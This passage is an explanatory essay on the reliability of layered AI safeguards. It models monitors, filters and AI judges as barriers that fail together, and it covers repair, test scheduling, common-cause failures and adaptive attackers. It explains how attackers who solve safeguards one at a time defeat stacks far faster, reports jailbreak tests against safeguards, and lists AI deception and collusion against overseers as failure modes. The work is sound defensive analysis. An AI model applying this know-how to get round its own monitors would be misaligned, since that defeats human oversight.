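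The fleet has a 92 per cent chance of getting through its first five years without a catastrophe. If it does, the chance of a catastrophe in the following five years is 63 per cent. The first five years are a very poor guide to the next five because the hospitals have been losing barriers all along.

The record is also weak evidence of how many barriers there are. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that each hospital has four such barriers or five. The chance of five clean years is 99 per cent if each has five, compared with 92 per cent if each has four. After five clean years, the assessor should therefore raise the probability of five barriers from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent. An inspection would be much more informative, because after five years it would find about 380 failed barriers out of 4,000, even if all five years had been clean.

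### What a fifth barrier buys

Adding a fifth barrier with the same failure rate multiplies each hospital's chance of catastrophe by the chance that the new barrier has failed. The new barrier has a 2 per cent chance of having failed after one year and an 18 per cent chance after ten, so it reduces the risk by the largest proportion while it is new.

| Time | Four barriers | Five barriers | Four barriers with half the failure rate |
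|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.015% | 0.0003% | 0.001% |
| 5 years | 7.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 66% | 18% | 7.9% |

With five barriers, the fleet reaches a 66 per cent risk after 14.7 years instead of ten, so an extra barrier that lasts 50 years on average delays that level of risk by less than five years. Making the existing four barriers fail half as often reduces the risk more over ten years, because the fleet then takes twice as long to reach any given level of risk. Over the first year, however, adding the fifth barrier reduces the risk more.

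The computed risk depends heavily on the failure rate. According to the 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), an industry guide to the testing of safety equipment, it is not unusual for similar components to fail at as little as a third or as much as three times the normal rate. If the hospitals' barriers failed at a third of the assumed rate, the ten-year risk would be 1.7 per cent. At three times the rate, a catastrophe within ten years would be practically certain. Industry can narrow such ranges with decades of failure records, which don't exist for AI safeguards.

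### Adding repair

A hospital can repair a failed monitor, but the calculation so far assumes that a failed barrier stays failed, as in the cancer model. Reliability engineers have long calculated the risk for repairable parts, and their methods fit barriers better in this respect.

Suppose the hospitals find and fix each failure after three months on average. The fleet has 4,000 barriers, of which about 80 fail each year. Each one is down for a quarter of a year, so about 20 are down at any moment, or 0.5 per cent. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the general formula for the probability *q* that a part is down at time *t*, where μ is the repair rate:

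q(t) = u/(u + μ) · [1 − exp(−(u + μ)t)]

With an average repair time of three months, μ is 4 a year, and the first factor is 0.02/4.02, or 0.498 per cent. The second factor starts at zero, because all the barriers work on the first day. It reaches 98 per cent of its final value within a year, so *q* hardly changes after that.

A catastrophe still requires all four barriers in one hospital to be down together. That happens when one barrier fails while the other three are already down. Any of the four can be the last, and a barrier can fail only if it is working, so Jahanian's method gives the rate for one hospital as

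4 · u(1 − q) · q³ = 4 × 0.02 × 0.995 × 0.00498³ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ a year

The same rate follows from a rule in *A Fast and Accurate Failure Frequency Approximation for k-Terminal Reliability Systems* (2017) for replacing several parallel parts with one equivalent part. Multiplying the rate by 1,000 hospitals and ten years gives a risk of 0.0098 per cent. The true figure is slightly lower because few barriers are down in the first months. Repair cuts the ten-year risk from 66 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

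Repair also changes the shape of the curve. Once *q* has settled, the rate no longer depends on *t*, so the hazard levels off at about 0.001 per cent a year for the whole fleet. A fleet with repair takes about sixteen years to build up the risk that a fleet without repair runs in its first year. An old hospital is no more dangerous than one that has been running for a year, and broken barriers no longer keep accumulating unnoticed during five years without a catastrophe.

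The benefit depends on how quickly people find the failures. Since three barriers must already be down when the fourth fails, the hazard varies roughly with the cube of the repair time. If repairs took a year on average instead of three months, the ten-year risk would be about fifty times higher, at about 0.5 per cent.

The benefit of repair also depends on covering every barrier. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) separates faults that automatic diagnosis detects at once, faults that people find in periodic tests, and faults that the tests miss and only a real emergency reveals. Suppose the hospitals repair three of the barriers as before, but no test can tell whether the shut-off works. The ten-year risk rises to about 0.14 per cent, which is fifteen times as high as with four repaired barriers but still far below 66 per cent. The fleet also starts to age again,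 with the hazard rising roughly in proportion to time as more shut-offs fail unnoticed.

### How often to inspect, and when

Many faults are found only when the barrier is tested. If tests take place every *T* years, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 on average, and the barrier is down *uT*/2 of the time. Testing every six months gives 0.02 × 0.5/2, the same 0.5 per cent as before, if repairs are quick. In a worked example by Jahanian, an industrial valve that fails about 0.013 times a year and is tested yearly is down 0.66 per cent of the time.

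Even if the four barriers in a hospital fail independently, the timing of their tests affects how often all four are down at once. If an inspector tests them all on the same day, each is most likely to be down just before the next visit. The 61508 Association calculates that all four are then down together 3.2 times as often as the product of their individual rates, 0.005⁴. If the inspector spreads the tests evenly over the six months, the figure drops to 0.52 times the product, because at least one barrier has always been tested recently. The Association notes that testing in rotation would be very unusual for the sensors that feed an industrial safety system.

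Those ratios describe how much of the time all four are down, which is what matters if a catastrophe also needs a rare trigger. In the hospitals it follows the fourth failure at once, so the calculation is slightly different:

- **All four on one day:** the four barriers must all fail within the same half-year. The chance of this is (1 − exp(−0.01))⁴, or about 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hospital. Over 20 half-years and 1,000 hospitals, the risk is 0.020 per cent.
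- **One barrier every six or seven weeks:** just before each visit, the four barriers have gone about 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 months without a test. Their chances of being down are about 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 per cent. Multiplying these, and adding up the 80 visits in ten years, gives a risk of about 0.007 per cent.

The hospitals could thus cut their risk by more than half with the same number of tests, just by changing the dates.

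More frequent tests are not always better. In an analysis of reactor safety systems published by Argonne National Laboratory in 1979, Jussi Vaurio and Dominic Sciaudone found that the best interval between tests would be zero if parts only failed at random and tests had no drawbacks. In practice, a test can take a part out of service or damage it, and somebody may forget to switch the part back on afterwards. In their study of a reactor's back-up water supply, failures linked to tests and to real emergencies contributed considerably to the time the supply was unavailable.

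The same trade-off applies when a monitor has to go offline for testing while the agent keeps working. If each test takes *d* years, the monitor is down for about *uT*/2 + *d*/*T* of the time, which is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*d*/*u*. With a one-hour test and the hospitals' failure rate, the best interval is about 39 days, which keeps the monitor down 0.2 per cent of the time. Daily tests would take it offline for one hour in 24, or 4 per cent of the time. That is eight times the downtime with six-monthly tests that take no time.

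### Barriers that every request tests afresh

A filter's random misses leave no lasting fault for an inspector to find. If *k* filters each miss a share p₁ to pₖ of dangerous requests, independently, then the chance that at least one of *n* requests gets past them all is

1 − (1 − p₁·p₂···pₖ)^n

Time does not appear in this formula. The risk follows the number of dangerous requests, and the age of the system makes no difference.

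Suppose the hospitals have four filters instead of the four lasting barriers, and each filter misses 3.22 per cent of dangerous requests. About one request in 930,000 gets past all four. If each hospital receives 100 dangerous requests a year, the fleet receives 100,000. The ten-year risk is again 66 per cent, but it builds up differently over time.

| Time | Four lasting barriers, no repair | Four filters |
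|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.015% | 10% |
| 5 years | 7.9% | 42% |
| 10 years | 66% | 66% |

With filters, the hazard is the same in the tenth year as in the first, as long as the number of requests stays the same. If the hospitals received twice as many requests, they would reach the 66 per cent risk in five years. A year without requests would add no risk, whereas monitors and shut-offs can break during such a year and leave the hospital more exposed when requests resume.

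A clean record is also stronger evidence here that the filters miss less than assumed, because at the assumed miss rate the fleet has only a 58 per cent chance of five clean years. If that rate is nevertheless right, the risk over the next five years is 42 per cent, the same as over the first five. A fifth filter that also misses 3.22 per cent would cut the hazard to about one thirty-first of its previous level, and unlike a fifth lasting barrier, it would cut it by the same factor in the tenth year as in the first.

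## Measuring and including shared causes of failure

The calculations for the 1,000 hospitals assume that one barrier's failure makes no other failure more likely. In practice, barriers often share a power supply, manufacturer, maintenance team or blind spot, which makes them fail together more often than the product of their failure rates. An assessor with records of joint failures can measure the difference. Without them, the assessor has to assume that some fraction of failures has a common cause and see how much the answer changes.

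### How often two barriers fail together

Suppose two filters each miss one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, they both miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests. Statisticians describe departures from independence with a correlation, φ (phi). It is 0 when the filters fail independently and 1 when they always miss the same requests. With miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail is

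P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

If φ is 0.4, this gives 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6 per cent. The second filter catches only 54 per cent of what the first one misses, although it catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests overall.

φ is hard to interpret when the miss rates differ. If one filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests and the other misses 50 per cent, φ cannot exceed 0.10, even if the weaker filter misses everything that the better one misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, uses a scale that is easier to read. The *effective number of layers* is how many independent layers would give the joint failure rate actually observed, if each failed at the geometric mean *g* of the real layers' rates:

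n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g), where g = (p₁·p₂···pₖ)^(1/k)

For the two filters with a joint miss rate of 4.6 per cent, *n* is ln 0.046 / ln 0.1, or about 1.3. It would be 2 if the filters were independent.

The lowest possible score can be above 1. A set of layers can't miss more than its best layer misses alone, so *n* is at least ln(p_min)/ln(g), where p_min is the best layer's miss rate. This minimum is 1 for two equal filters and 1.74 for the filters that miss 1 and 50 per cent. A score of 1.74 for that pair would mean that the weaker filter adds nothing.

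### AI judges that miss the same actions

Yang measured joint failures on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as commands that delete a database or copy a password. Safeguards should have blocked 560 of them. The first layer of safeguards was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other layers were four AI judges, general-purpose models that read each action and allow or block it. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the other three were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

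Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2 per cent did, which corresponds to a φ of 0.43 and 1.3 effective layers. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent. When the rules were combined with one of those judges, 1.3 per cent got past both, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

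The exact figures depend on how one counts actions that a layer refers to a person. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so it missed 1.4 per cent of the 560 if referrals count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they count as misses. The right choice depends on whether anybody will review the referrals. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice, but the main pattern did not.

| Layers | Effective layers, referrals count as caught | Effective layers, referrals count as missed |
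|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and any one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |

With referrals counted as misses, all four judges missed 19 of the 560 actions, or 3.4 per cent. Independence predicts 0.03 per cent.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested it on two of the three collections of actions. Pairing it with each of the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.43 effective layers, about as many as pairing two Claude models, while pairing it with the rules gave about 1.8.

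A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but caught none of the dangerous actions that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions, but caught a few that such panels missed.

The good result for the rules warrants caution. All three collections came from the project that built the rule layer, and its developers had tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after seeing another. The rules missed 53 per cent on the third, which covered cloud services and other areas they were not written for. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the others miss. Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky commands that another team had collected. Every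 layer missed most of them, and the misses of the rules and judge in each pair were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Yang had also set a standard in advance for calling the rules and the judges independent, and the data did not meet it. Yang detected no correlation between the two, but there were too few combined failures to rule out a substantial one. None of the actions came from an attacker adapting to the safeguards, and correlation under attack may be higher.

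Assuming that the filters fail independently could understate the hospitals' risk by a factor of thousands. In the earlier example, four independent filters that each miss 3.22 per cent let through one dangerous request in 930,000. If they were worth only 1.65 effective layers, like Yang's four judges, they would let through one in 290, and the fleet's 100,000 dangerous requests a year would cause almost one catastrophe a day. The figure of 1.65 may not apply to filters with lower miss rates.

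### Why separate designs fail together

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method relies on different teams making different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new experiments with the method now that AI models have made code cheap to write.

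*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and ran every version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of tests.

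Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, the failure rates that Knight and Leveson list would imply about 127 such tests, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers made the same mistakes. For example, four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers.

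The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that a calculation which assumes independence can make N-version programming look much safer than it is, but they did not conclude that the method is useless. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

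Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already proved that differences in difficulty are enough to produce joint failures. Call the difficulty of an input the share of all possible programs, written separately to the same specification, that would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random fail independently on any given input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the mean of the squared difficulty, which equals

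P(both fail) = p² + σ²

where *p* is the average difficulty and σ² is its variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise joint failures are more common than *p*², even if the programmers never met and share no habits of thought.

Their result applies to two filters. Suppose one dangerous request in ten is hard, and each filter misses 64 per cent of the hard requests and 4 per cent of the rest. Each filter then misses 10 per cent overall. If the filters fail independently on any given request, together they miss 0.1 × 0.64² + 0.9 × 0.04², or 4.2 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent given by multiplying their overall miss rates. A third filter of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate only to 2.6 per cent, because almost every request that gets past two filters is hard.

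Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case where each program fails on average once in 5,000 inputs and the designers want the majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. The designers would need five programs if the programs failed independently, but seventeen with the range of difficulty among inputs that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable. Hidden differences in risk between deployments have a similar effect, and can also distort the curves from which an assessor infers the number of stages.

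Difficulty may also explain why Yang's judges missed the same actions, but the data aren't sufficient to show how much of the overlap it explains. Yang rated an action as difficult if layers outside the pair also missed it. By that measure, difficulty accounted for between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used for the rating and how referrals were counted. The rating is imprecise, so the remainder is not evidence of a common flaw in the judges. Yang also found that disguised commands got past two judges at once less often than other dangerous actions did, though there were few cases.

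Knight and Leveson point out that a risk calculation depends on whether programs fail on the same input, not on why they do. The reason matters when choosing a remedy. If hard requests cause the shared failures, those requests will probably be hard for a judge from another company too.

### Comparing alignment techniques on paper

Nobody can yet measure joint failure rates for methods meant to keep much more capable AI systems safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, instead compare seven techniques by asking which conditions could make each one fail. They consider seven such conditions:

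- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, usually in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** systems start pretending to share human goals early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people who oversee them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
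- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a system behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere.

| Technique | How it works | May fail because of | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training rewards answers that people rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | |
| AI feedback | An AI model rates the answers by written principles | The same five, and collusion | |
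| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion | |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | Cost |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation | |
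| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost | Capability, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AI systems and train a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation | Deception, collusion |

The last row is partly unclear because Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but warn in the text that it may be prone to both.

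The three techniques that require the fewest resources to use with current models, in the first three rows, share five failure conditions, so combining them may add much less safety than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering share only one, generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

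A comparison like this can show where to look for joint failures, but it cannot give their rate. The chance that two techniques fail together is the sum, over all conditions, of the chance of each condition times the chance that both techniques fail in it. The table only suggests which terms of this sum might be above zero. Two techniques that share five conditions, each with a chance of 0.1 per cent, are less likely to fail together than two that share one condition with a chance of 20 per cent and always fail in it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and don't claim that their list of conditions is complete.

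### A single cause that defeats all four barriers

The correlation φ suits filters, but for lasting failures an assessor needs a rate of joint failure over time. Reliability engineers have used the *beta factor* for this since the 1970s. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, β is the share of a part's failure rate that comes from common causes, such as vibration, heat or poor maintenance. The rest of its failures are independent. If each of *k* similar parts has a small chance *p* of having failed, the chance that all of them have failed is approximately

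P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

If each part fails with a probability of 1 per cent and β is 10 per cent, two parts both fail with a probability of 0.108 per cent, about eleven times the 0.01 per cent expected if failures were independent. A third part reduces this only to 0.100 per cent, because the probability of a common-cause failure stays the same however many parts there are. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, says that common causes typically account for one failure in ten. Jones concludes that using more than two or three identical parts usually gains little.

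The hospitals' four barriers differ from each other, so suppose that common causes are much rarer there and account for only one barrier failure in a thousand. Each common cause, perhaps a mistake by an administrator with access to all four barriers, makes them all fail at once in that hospital. Each barrier fails 0.02 times a year, so a common cause occurs 0.00002 times a year in each hospital. Across 1,000 hospitals, that makes 0.02 a year, or 0.1 over five years. The chance of at least one in that time is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent.

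| Time | Independent failures only | Common cause only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.015% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 years | 7.9% | 9.5% | 17% |
| 10 years | 66% | 18% | 72% |

A shared cause that accounts for one failure in a thousand more than doubles the five-year risk and multiplies the first-year risk by about 130. The relative increase is largest at the start because the shared cause has the same hazard on the first day as in the tenth year, like a cancer that needs only one mutation.

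The common cause also removes most of the benefit of repair. When the hospitals fix each failure within three months on average, the ten-year risk from independent failures is about 0.01 per cent. The common cause still adds 18 percentage points, because all four barriers fail at once, before anyone can repair them. Without repair, adding a fifth barrier that is vulnerable to the same cause reduces the five-year risk from 17 per cent to 10. If all failures were independent, it would reduce the risk from 7.9 per cent to 0.8. If common causes accounted for one failure in ten, as in Jones's estimate, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year would be 86 per cent.

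The beta factor in this form assumes that a common cause defeats every barrier, but many causes defeat only some. Suppose the monitor and the shut-off run on the same server, and one in ten of each one's failures disables both. The other two barriers still have to fail separately. The five-year risk rises from 7.9 to 14 per cent, and the first-year risk from 0.015 to 0.09 per cent. This is a smaller effect than that of the cause that defeats all four barriers, even though the server failure is a hundred times as common.

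To reduce β, Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, keeping systems physically apart, and avoiding common power supplies and controls. Software can't be kept physically apart in the same way. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the method to digital control systems by identifying the features that could make redundant software fail at the same time. An assessor of AI safeguards could similarly ask which barriers share an underlying model, training data or an administrator's password. Turning the answers into a value for β would still require failure records or an openly acknowledged guess.

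### Flaws that many deployments have in common

The common causes so far have acted within one hospital. A flaw can also affect the same barrier in every hospital, which has the opposite effect on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the developer runs one monitor for all 1,000 hospitals instead of one for each. The shared monitor fails at the same rate of 0.02 a year and then stays down everywhere. The other three barriers remain separate, and no common cause acts within any hospital.

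| Over ten years | Separate monitors | One monitor for all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of catastrophes | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Chance of at least one | 66% | 18% |
| Average number, if there are any | 1.6 | 6.0 |

The risk to each hospital is the same in both columns, and so is the expected number of catastrophes. With one monitor, however, the catastrophes come in clusters. There is an 82 per cent chance that the monitor lasts all ten years and no catastrophe occurs. If it fails early, many hospitals have one fewer barrier for years, and several catastrophes are likely.

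The expected number of catastrophes equals the chance of at least one times the average number when there are any. If the expected number stays the same, anything that makes catastrophes cluster therefore lowers the chance of at least one. This is an improvement if a single catastrophe would end human civilisation, because later ones could not add to the harm. But if each would kill a thousand people, six together may be worse than six spread over many years, because emergency services would have to deal with all of them at once.

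This comparison does not show that a developer should give every hospital the same safeguards. It assumes that a shared monitor fails as often as a separate one, but a monitor that protects 1,000 hospitals is a more attractive target. Sharing a monitor also makes a record without catastrophes weaker evidence of safety. Each hospital faces the same risk either way, but the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 34 per cent with separate monitors and 82 per cent with a single one.

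### Inherited faults and genomic instability

Both kinds of dependence have counterparts in cancer. The inherited first hit in retinoblastoma corresponds to a monitor that never worked in any of the 1,000 hospitals. With such a monitor, the fleet's first-year risk would be 0.8 per cent instead of 0.015 per cent, about fifty times as high. Tumours also cluster in inherited cases, as catastrophes do when the hospitals share a single monitor. Little reports in *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* that more than 60 per cent of inherited cases have tumours in both eyes.

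In other cancers, one change speeds up later ones. *Caretaker* genes keep a cell's DNA intact. If a cell loses one, mutations accumulate faster in the rest of its DNA, a condition called *genomic instability*. Little describes an inherited form of colon cancer in which patients usually have one faulty copy of a gene that helps correct DNA copying errors. The other copy is enough to keep the repair working, but if a cell loses that copy too, its mutation rate rises.

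A barrier that protects other barriers acts as a caretaker. Suppose that the hospitals' monitor also warns staff when somebody tampers with the sandbox, the approval rule or the shut-off, and that after the monitor fails, each of the other three fails at a rate of 0.06 a year instead of 0.02. The fleet's five-year risk rises from 7.9 to 49 per cent, even though no single event defeats more than one barrier. An assessor who looked only for simultaneous failures would find none and might wrongly assume that the barriers fail independently.

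The acceleration would be hard to see in the timing of catastrophes. While failures are rare, the tripled rates make the risk about ten times as high, but it still rises with the same power of time. Cancer researchers have a similar difficulty. Some regard genomic instability as an early step in colon cancer, while others argue that ordinary mutation rates and the faster growth of altered cells explain the disease well enough. According to Little, models with and without genomic instability fit American colon cancer rates equally well, so the way those rates rise with age doesn't settle the dispute. An operator of AI systems could settle the equivalent question by comparing how often barriers fail in hospitals with and without a working monitor.

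### When an extra barrier adds risk

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three mechanisms:

- **Common-mode error:** an added part can cause the whole system to fail. A new guard may turn out to be working for the thieves and help them past the others.
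- **Social shirking:** each guard takes less care because others are also on watch.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected take larger risks.

All three have plausible counterparts in AI safety. A new monitor may need access to the other safeguards, which would let whoever takes over the monitor switch them off. A person who approves an agent's actions may read them less carefully because a filter has already checked them. A company with more safeguards may release a more dangerous model.

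Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism could work, but not how strong it is at a real facility. Sagan accepted that his argument does not rule out a large benefit from more guards, and claimed only that the number of guards needs careful thought.

Using the hospitals' figures, a fifth barrier reduces the expected number of catastrophes over five years from 0.082 to 0.008 if the barriers otherwise fail independently. The first mechanism cancels this gain if about one in 1,350 of the new barrier's failures causes the other four to fail. In the first year, about one in 130,000 is enough to cancel the gain, because the original four are very unlikely to have all failed by then.

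## Including an adversary who adapts

The miss rates in the earlier calculations are how often a barrier fails on the requests that happen to reach it. An *adaptive adversary* is an attacker who changes approach after learning how the barriers respond. This attacker searches for requests that a barrier misses and sends those, so the failure rate depends on the attacker as well as the barrier.

### Why a measured miss rate is not a constant

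Suppose dangerous requests come in two types, and a filter misses 0.5 per cent of type A and 50 per cent of type B. If 99 in 100 test requests are of type A, the filter misses about 1 per cent of requests in the test. An attacker who discovers the difference sends only type B, so the same filter now misses 50 per cent of requests, about 50 times the rate in the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the mathematics of joint software failures to this problem. If two barriers A and B miss a particular attack *x* with probabilities θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), independently of each other, then the chance that both miss the next attack is

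P(both miss) = Σ P(x)·θ_A(x)·θ_B(x)

where P(x) is the chance that the next attack is *x*, and the sum runs over all possible attacks. The defenders' work determines the θ values, but the attackers choose P(x). A test gives the value of the sum only for the mix of attacks that the testers chose.

Comparing two designs with a second filter shows how much this matters. In the first, the added filter has the same strengths and weaknesses as the original. In the second, it has the opposite ones, missing 50 per cent of type A and 0.5 per cent of type B.

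| Design | Both miss, on the test | Both miss, if the attacker sends only type B |
|---|---|---|
| Second filter with the same weakness | 0.25% | 25% |
| Second filter with the opposite weakness | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The designs look equally good on the test. The filter with the opposite profile misses 49.5 per cent of the test attacks by itself, so a buyer who ranked filters by their separate scores would reject it. Littlewood and Strigini use the term *tailored diversity* for choosing each layer to be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. They urge testers to report results by type of attack instead of as one average. An assessor should then use the joint miss rate for the worst type, though even that figure is too low if attackers find a type that nobody tested.

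Littlewood and Strigini argue, against some security specialists, that probability applies to deliberate attacks because the defender doesn't know when the next successful attack will come and the attacker doesn't know the system's weaknesses. They accept that some of the estimates will be very poor. There is plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds but almost none on a single attack by a hostile government.

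### Searching for all the gaps at once, or one at a time

Take four barriers that each let through one attempt in a hundred. An attacker who must get past all four by luck needs, on average,

1/(p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄) = 100⁴ = 100 million attempts.

An attacker who can solve the barriers one at a time needs

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄ = 400 attempts.

The first figure applies if the barriers fail independently, every attempt is a fresh random draw, and the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. The second applies if the attacker can tell which barriers an attempt has passed and can keep what worked against one while changing the rest, and if solving one barrier doesn't undo the solution to another. Both are for an attacker with unlimited attempts against barriers that don't change. If the attacker works through a finite list without repeating anything, both averages fall by about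 half.

Partial information gives results in between. An attacker who can solve the barriers only in pairs needs an average of 2 × 10,000, or 20,000, attempts. A fifth barrier multiplies the blind attacker's average by 100, to 10 billion attempts, but adds only 100 attempts for the attacker who solves one barrier at a time. That attacker would need about 124 attempts to get past the hospitals' four filters, which together let through one random request in 930,000.

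Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, treat the number of attempts as the counterpart of time to failure in reliability engineering. If time is measured in attempts, an attacker who solves barriers one at a time follows the form of Armitage and Doll's model. Filters that test every request afresh normally count together as a single stage. But the attacker keeps what they learn about each filter, so each one becomes a separate stage, and the chance of success rises steeply with the number of attempts.

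| Attempts allowed | Success by blind search | Success one barrier at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00002% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 0.0004% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 99% |

Defenders can use this in three ways. The first is to withhold feedback. An attacker needs to know which barrier stopped an attempt to keep the parts that worked, so giving the same reply whichever barrier acted raises the number of attempts needed back towards 100 million. The drawback is that honest users don't learn why the system refused them either.

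Limits on attempts are also more effective than they look. Halving the limit from 100 to 50 cuts the success rate of the one-at-a-time search from 1.8 to 0.16 per cent, but only halves the success rate of a blind search. The limit has to apply to the attacker, though, not just to each account. An attacker with 20 accounts and 20 attempts on each has a 57 per cent chance of success if they can use what they learned on earlier accounts, and about a 0.09 per cent chance if they have to start from nothing on each one.

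The third is to respond quickly. At one attempt a minute, a blind search would take 190 years, but the 400 attempts of a one-at-a-time search take less than seven hours, so a weekly review of the logs would come too late. If the defenders replaced all four barriers after every 100 attempts, so that old solutions stopped working, the one-at-a-time search would need an average of about 5,400 attempts instead of 400.

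None of this helps much if the barriers share a serious flaw. Littlewood and Strigini point out that having more servers multiplies the work for attackers who must work out a separate password for each one, but adds almost no work for attackers who find a defect common to all of them. Similarly, Gashi and colleagues found that giving each of an industrial motor controller's three communication channels its own encryption key could greatly increase an attacker's effort, but could not make up for a serious weakness in the encryption itself.

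### Seven safeguards under attack

Yang measured joint failures on fixed tests, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used automated attacks that adapted to each safeguard. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training, on 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included text filters, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model, which is a separate AI model that judges whether requests and answers are harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that researchers often confuse.

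One question is whether the *same harmful requests* get past two safeguards when the attacker can reword each request to suit each safeguard. Leaving out the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlation φ for the fifteen remaining pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values aren't clear evidence of a large shared weakness, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, the successes of any two runs also correlated, at 0.62 on average. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, and the no-safeguard correlation varied by 0.094 from one pair of runs to another, so no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded it.

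Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguards were in place. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. They conclude that they can't trace the shared failures to particular pairs of safeguards with this experiment, not that the safeguards are independent.

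An assessor can also measure whether *the same input*, word for word, gets past both safeguards. The formula for φ and joint failures requires this measurement because every barrier in a real system receives the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave 800 attack inputs to every safeguard. Two of the safeguards blocked none of them, so their failures perfectly matched each other and those of the unprotected model. An assessor who saw only the pair's correlation of 1 might look for a common blind spot, when in fact neither safeguard was doing anything. Comparing both with the unprotected model prevents this mistake.

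An operator needs to know how often the assembled stack fails when someone attacks it as a whole. Without the guard model, attacks on the other six safeguards together succeeded for 57 per cent of the requests. In separate tests, 47 per cent of the requests had got past all six, so an operator would have predicted that rate for the stack. The best of the six on its own let through 65 per cent, so combining them lowered the rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

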